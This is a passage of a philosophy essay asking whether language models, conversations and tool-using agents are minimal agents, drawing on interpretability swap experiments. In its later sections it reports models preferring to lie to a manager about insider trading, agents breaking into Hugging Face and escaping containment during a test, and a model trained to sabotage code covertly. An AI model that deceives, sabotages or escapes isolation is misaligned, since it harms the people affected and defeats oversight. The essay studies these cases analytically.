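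The argument doesn't count against agency, because Sripada accepts that such agents can deliberate, plan and choose. Its conclusion about responsibility is less secure. An agent whose reward function favours doing whatever morality requires might respond to moral reasons in the way needed for responsibility on Fischer and Ravizza's account. Sripada answers that another agent might start with a function that favours only its selfish interests, and that learning could not change this. That may excuse the selfish agent, but it doesn't show that the first agent deserves no credit, unless people are responsible only for acts that come from preferences they are responsible for having. Sripada hoped to avoid relying on that older and more controversial claim.

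The argument about people also assumes that human goals ultimately work like a reward function. Abel and colleagues call the idea that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal another of the field's dogmas. If some human goals don't work that way, people may be able to revise what they most want in ways that DQN could not.

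## Are language models and the agents built on them agents in this sense?

Whether DQN influences its own future after training depends on what we count as its state. The same question arises for each of the nested systems that the term "language model" covers. The innermost is a network that has learned to predict text, which engineers usually train further by reinforcement learning. When someone chats with it, the network becomes part of a running conversation, in which whatever it writes is added to its next input. A program can also give it tools and stored memory, and companies usually call the result an AI agent. These systems keep different information from one moment to the next, so some may meet the minimal definition of agency while others do not.

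### A network that predicts text

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) uses GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to explain how such a network works. Later models are larger and can also process images and sound, but they share its basic design. The program splits a text into tokens and turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, so that related words get similar lists. It also marks each token's position. The lists then pass through 96 blocks, one after another. In each block, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one token take in information from others, which can connect a verb with a subject many words earlier. Another network then transforms the result. After the last block, the program gives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

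The network learns by predicting how real texts continue. Given "Elephants don't play", an untrained network might assign a high probability to "purple". If the text continues with "chess", the training procedure calculates how to change each weight so that "chess" would have been a little more probable, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this over a large amount of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3.

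After training, the network's weights stay fixed, and it retains nothing else after processing a text. If two people send it questions, the first question has no effect on the answer to the second. As with DQN, counting the weights as state hardly helps the network qualify as an agent, because they no longer change.

While the network is processing a text, however, the numbers each block outputs, called activations, determine the next block's output. We can treat the text as the environment $E$, the activations after one block as $S$, and the activations after the next block as $S'$. The text and the weights determine every activation, so once the text is known, $S$ adds no information about $S'$, and $I(S';S \mid E)$ is zero. But if an experimenter changes the activations after block 40 and leaves the text alone, the activations after block 41 will change too. The network therefore has self-influence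 in the causal sense, but only while it produces one token.

A language model's activations could have meaning on Dretske's account, for the same reason as AlexNet's. Training the model to predict the next word connects a pattern of activity to certain words because the pattern tends to occur in texts where those words come next. But the model fails Butlin's test of sensitivity to later success, because its guesses during this training don't affect which text comes next.

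### The same network after reinforcement learning

Engineers then train the network on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which can come from people or another model. In one method, the network writes several solutions to a problem, and the training rewards each according to how good it is compared with the others. Barandiaran and Almendros credit this method for the success of DeepSeek-R1.

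Suppose the network makes four attempts at a long sum and gets two right. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Writing down a subtotal brings no reward itself, but the network becomes more likely to do it because correct answers tend to follow. Writing a subtotal resembles the action in our earlier example that gave no reward but led to a state where a reward of 10 was available, so there is a good case that the network now passes Butlin's test. The case is weaker when training scores every step separately, because each step then brings its own reward.

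After reinforcement learning, the network has the same blocks and still works with fixed weights, so what it keeps from one text to the next doesn't change, and its self-influence is as brief as before. But its activations now have the effects they do partly because of how well its earlier answers turned out.

### A conversation

To write more than one token, the program adds each new token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The text so far is therefore a lasting state of the conversation, and the user's next message is input from the environment. If the user writes "Yes, please", the reply will depend on whether the model has just offered to book a train ticket or to cancel one. The same message can lead to different next states depending on the present state, so the conversation has self-influence.

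The program usually also keeps the activations it has computed for earlier tokens, because recomputing them for every new token would waste time. The text and the weights determine what is in this cache, so it isn't a private memory, though it may look like one. If someone deleted the cache, the program could rebuild it from the text and continue as before.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only that they had done so. Every run that reached this point had the same text, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When the model was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread over all ten. When the text stated the secret choice, the model assigned that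 option about 99.9 per cent of its answer probability. When the model's own earlier choice was in the text, its later answers matched that choice about 99 per cent of the time.

Everything that distinguishes one run of a conversation with a language model from another is in the text, whereas a person who secretly picks a number has something in her head that nobody could work out from the conversation. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the network has no internal state and compare it with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

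Whether this counts against self-influence depends on whether we treat the text as part of the system. If we don't, the network only reacts to the text, but if we do, the system's own state has a large effect on what it does next. Including the text seems better for a conversation, because the text is the only thing that both changes and lasts from one token to the next, and we could hardly describe the conversation without it. This does make the state unusually easy to tamper with, since a user with access to the program can delete a sentence or insert words that the model never wrote. But a state can be internal even if outsiders can alter it, as surgeons can alter a brain.

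### Tools and memory files

A larger program can let the network search the web, run code or send instructions to other software. The program reads the network's output, carries out any instructions it finds there, and adds the results to the text. Barandiaran and Almendros describe other common additions: stored memory, prompts that make the network write a plan first or check its own work, and several copies working together. Newer models often plan and check their work without special prompts because they have been trained to.

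Stored memory lets a system influence itself beyond a single conversation. Suppose an assistant notes in a file that its user is allergic to nuts. A month later, in a new conversation, the program adds the note to the network's input, and the network suggests a different cake than it would have without the note. The weights are the same, but the system has changed its own future by writing the note. It can also change its future by altering the world, for example by editing a program it will have to run the next day.

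*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* proposes roughly this boundary. To qualify as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and keep some record of the environment between interactions. A basic chatbot does not qualify, but an assistant with tools and memory files could. The proposal is about how engineers should use the word "agent" and deliberately leaves aside the philosophical question of agency.

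The program around a language model can greatly affect what the whole system can do. Barandiaran and Almendros report that tools and similar additions have significantly raised language models' scores on standard tests. Crediting those gains to the network alone would be misleading.

### Changing a representation

The minimal definition also requires that a system's states affect what it does because of what they mean. Researchers can test part of this in a language model by changing a pattern of activity inside it and seeing what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

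They first needed to find patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$. A small change to these numbers alters the activations in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how large this effect was and averaged it over many positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

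They then combined $J_\ell$ with the network's own rule for turning final activations into scores for words. The result, which they call the Jacobian lens, links each word in the vocabulary to a pattern that generally makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later. The average matters because, in a single text, a pattern might make a word more likely for reasons specific to that text.

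To intervene, they measure the strengths of two of these patterns and swap the two values. If the "spider" pattern has a strength of 8 and the "ant" pattern a strength of 1, they change these to 1 and 8 and leave the rest of the activations alone.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes a test in which the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs". The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the sentence nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

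In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". If the network had stored the country separately for each kind of question, a single swap would have changed at most one answer.

The researchers found something similar when the model wrote rhyming couplets. The pattern for the rhyming word was already present at the start of the line it would end, and when they replaced it with the pattern for another word, the whole line changed. A state that represented a later word therefore affected the words leading up to it. Barandiaran and Almendros had cited evidence that language models have difficulty taking future tokens into account, an ability they consider basic to human planning. The couplets show that a model can take future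 tokens into account at least over the length of a line.

The method also worked when researchers asked the model to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the strongest pattern was "Soccer", and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model name rugby. This is compatible with Shkolnikov's result. The text so far can put the model into a state that favours soccer, but that state would be the same in every run, so there would be no private choice specific to one run.

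The network can do some things without these patterns. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. With the strongest of these patterns removed throughout a text, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

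The lens mainly finds concepts that a single token can express, and its results are hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues say it gives an approximate and incomplete picture of what the model represents.

### Does the representation mean anything to the model?

These experiments show that a representation affects what the model writes, which a correlation alone could not show. An effect can still be unrelated to meaning, as when a soprano's note shatters a glass whatever words she sings. But the pattern for "China" had four different effects, each correct for China given the question. It is hard to describe what these effects have in common without mentioning what the pattern represents.

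But the experiments can't show why the pattern has these effects. If lightning produced an exact copy of the network, every swap would have the same result in the copy, although nothing in the copy's past would explain why "China" leads to "Beijing". The real network makes this connection because engineers trained it on human writing, in which the pattern occurred where China was the subject. If the pattern had occurred just as often in writing on unrelated subjects, training would not have linked it to Beijing. On Dretske's account, this history is enough to give the pattern the function of indicating something.

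What it indicates is less clear. The lens finds patterns by their tendency to produce words, so the pattern for "spider" might indicate spiders, or only that the word "spider" would be useful. Some results favour the first reading. When a model read the letters of a protein sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function, and when it read computer code with a bug, the lens showed "ERROR", though the texts mentioned neither the function nor the bug. The model has learned about such things mainly from what people have written, but a person who knows about China only from newspapers can still think about China.

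Anthropic's comparison of a network before and after its later training also bears on meaning. In one text, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a medicine, apparently without knowing it was dangerous. The patterns for "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the trained assistant while it was still processing the user's message, but in the earlier network only when it began to write a reply. The later training seems to have taught the network to respond to the danger itself rather than only predict the text. If the training did so because warnings led to better ratings, the patterns have the kind of history that Butlin requires.

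Other accounts of meaning are harder to satisfy. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test, information is meaningful only if a system needs it to keep existing. Swapping France for China makes an answer wrong but doesn't endanger the network or the conversation. We could treat correct answers as survival, but then we would have chosen the goal.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that any experiment of this kind could show that a model's words have meaning for it. He argues that meaning depends on a practice in which people give reasons, make commitments and hold one another to them. When a person talks to a language model, only the person can judge whether an answer is correct, and only people are accountable for the consequences. A model might report its own internal states accurately and still not take part in the practice, because taking part depends on its position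 among others, not on what it can do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

This argument about promises and responsibility is serious and supports much of what Keshet says about them, but its requirements are too strict for minimal agency. Neither the bird that pecks at red pellets nor a bacterium has ever made a commitment or given a reason. If meaning in Fenoglio's sense were necessary, the minimal definition would exclude nearly everything except people.

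### Must an agent produce itself?

Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models by the three conditions of *Defining Agency*: an agent must be an individual, have its own norms, and be the active source of its interaction with the world. They think a language model clearly fails the first two and partly fails the third.

The model isn't an individual because it doesn't produce or maintain itself. People build it and keep it running, and the hardware works the same way whatever program it runs. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the individual would be, since the text, the network and the machine are all candidates. The model has no norms of its own because training measures its errors by a standard that people supplied, and doing badly doesn't threaten its existence. It is less clear whether the model meets the third condition, being a source of what happens. The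 network reacts to whatever text it receives, but in a conversation it also adds to the text it reacts to next. Barandiaran and Almendros picture it as something that rolls downhill but can reshape the slope as it goes, and they accept that tools and planning make it more of a source.

They also reject the idea that a language model merely repeats text. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", and say it can carry out tasks with a purposeful structure because it learned from people who had purposes.

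Some of their supporting evidence is less secure. They cite ARC-AGI-3, a test designed for agents, as one that people find easy and models find hard, but they also say that rapid progress keeps making such tests obsolete. They also worry that small errors would accumulate without supervision. If a task has 50 steps and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. This holds if errors stay uncorrected, but a system that checks its work can catch some. Barandiaran and Almendros say that models never notice a mistake unless someone prompts them. Yet the lens showed "ERROR" in response to a bug that nobody had mentioned. When researchers told a model not to think about something and the concept appeared anyway, patterns for "damn" and "failure" often appeared with it.

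None of this overturns their verdict, which depends mainly on self-production and on having something at stake. A model that solved every puzzle and corrected every mistake would still not make its own parts or die if it failed. The minimal definition requires neither, so someone can accept their whole account of how language models are built and still count some systems built on these models as minimal agents.

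### Degrees and kinds of agency

Dung gives a more permissive answer by measuring agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Only goal-directedness is necessary for agency, in a minimal sense that allows a chess program to have goals. He thinks sufficiently complex language models meet this condition because we can best predict them by attributing to them the goal of accurate text prediction. That goal suits a network before reinforcement learning, but once the network has been trained into an assistant, goals such as finishing a piece of code would often give better predictions.

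A plain language model has no autonomy, because it does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, and no efficacy, because it only produces text, which a person must then act on. Dung applies the point about efficacy to people too, saying that someone with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving his eyes, is still an agent but has less efficacy than before. A program that carries out the model's instructions gives it efficacy, and one that runs it every morning to check a mailbox gives it some autonomy, without any change to the network.

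Dung's profile is useful for comparing the layers, but his minimum is that talk of goals helps us predict the system, while the minimal definition requires that meaning helps explain what the system does. The swapping experiments are better evidence that meaning helps explain it than successful prediction alone.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* also grades systems, but its deciding condition is adaptation, which it takes from Kenton and colleagues' definition. It gives language models a modest rank because, on its view, they can adapt to what is in the text but represent only how prompts and responses tend to go together, not what would happen if they intervened. This description fits a plain model better than one with tools. A coding agent that changes a line, runs the program and finds that it now crashes has intervened and seen the result, which it can use in its next attempt.

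Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, asks what kind of agency a system would have, rather than how much. His typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult who signs a contract is an individual, human, legal agent. A company is a collective, non-human, legal agent. An AI system would be an individual, non-human agent, and Fourie considers these cases, both moral and legal, the most controversial. He thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but wants to leave room for legal agency, which is the ability of a legal person to create, change or end rights and duties through its actions.

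Whether a system is a legal agent depends on the law, and the answer needn't match the minimal definition. A small child acts long before she can make a contract, and a legislature could, for convenience, give legal status to a program that had no internal meanings.

### Whose objective is it?

Two further accounts depend on where a system's goals come from. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. Basic agency is goal-directed action that responds to the environment, and a bacterium has it. Autonomous agency also requires the ability to set one's own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and reflect on one's values. Moral agents can be responsible for meeting moral requirements.

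Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. Their two main reasons are that the systems pursue objectives people programmed into them and that they don't adapt to new circumstances by themselves. The second reason was always stronger against a bare network than against a conversation, and it is now weak against programs with tools and memory. The assistant that wrote down its user's allergy changed its later behaviour because of something it learned after training, although its weights stayed the same.

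The argument then depends on the first reason, which is hard to defend because a bacterium didn't choose to seek sugar any more than a language model chose its training. Formosa and colleagues could say that sugar is good for the bacterium, while a correct answer does nothing for the model. But then they would be relying on the requirement that something be at stake, and it would no longer matter that somebody else supplied the objective. Their comparison of AI systems with people whose values come from oppressive upbringings is more convincing, but it concerns autonomous agency, and people with such upbringings still act.

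Shkolnikov defines agency as "behavior driven by an objective belonging to the system itself". His definition requires neither consciousness nor free will, and he suggests that bacteria and the Venus flytrap may meet it. He doubts that any experiment has yet shown that a language model meets the definition.

Some of his own experiments used a fictional trading program called Alpha that had traded on secret information about a merger. He measured how strongly each model favoured denying this to Alpha's manager. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager in the text didn't already know about the tip than when she did. So the manager's knowledge affected the models' preferences, though how much depended heavily on how he worded the question.

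It was harder to show that the models had an objective of their own. Telling a model that Alpha's goal was to maximise returns made denial more likely even when denial would lose money, so the model wasn't simply pursuing the stated goal. Shkolnikov also compared giving the models only a reason to hide the tip with giving them the reason and telling them to hide it. The instruction raised the preference for denial by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that the prompt, the training data or the surrounding program could account for all the deception he observed, so he sees no need to suppose a further objective inside the model.

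Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their ability to attack computer systems. The agents used tools, exchanged messages stored outside the models, and escaped the isolation meant to contain them. He points out that the test had given the agents their task, and that a program kept running the models, stored their messages and returned the results of their actions. He takes the incident as strong evidence of ability and danger, but not of agency in the models.

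Shkolnikov has a point if the candidate for agency is the network alone. A network that stops pursuing a task when someone switches off the surrounding program was not keeping the task going by itself. But the network together with its program and stored messages did pursue the task through many steps, some of which nobody had intended. The minimal definition lets us ask whether that larger system was an agent, and the program Shkolnikov treats as an outside influence is part of that system.

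He also conflates an objective that originated in a system with one that is a lasting part of how the system works. Anthropic describes a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the code looked unremarkable. It showed no such words in a normal model. The objective came from the researchers' training, not from a prompt, and signs of it persisted from one request to the next. If the objective wasn't the model's own because training had produced it, then the bird's habit of pecking at red pellets isn't the bird's own either.
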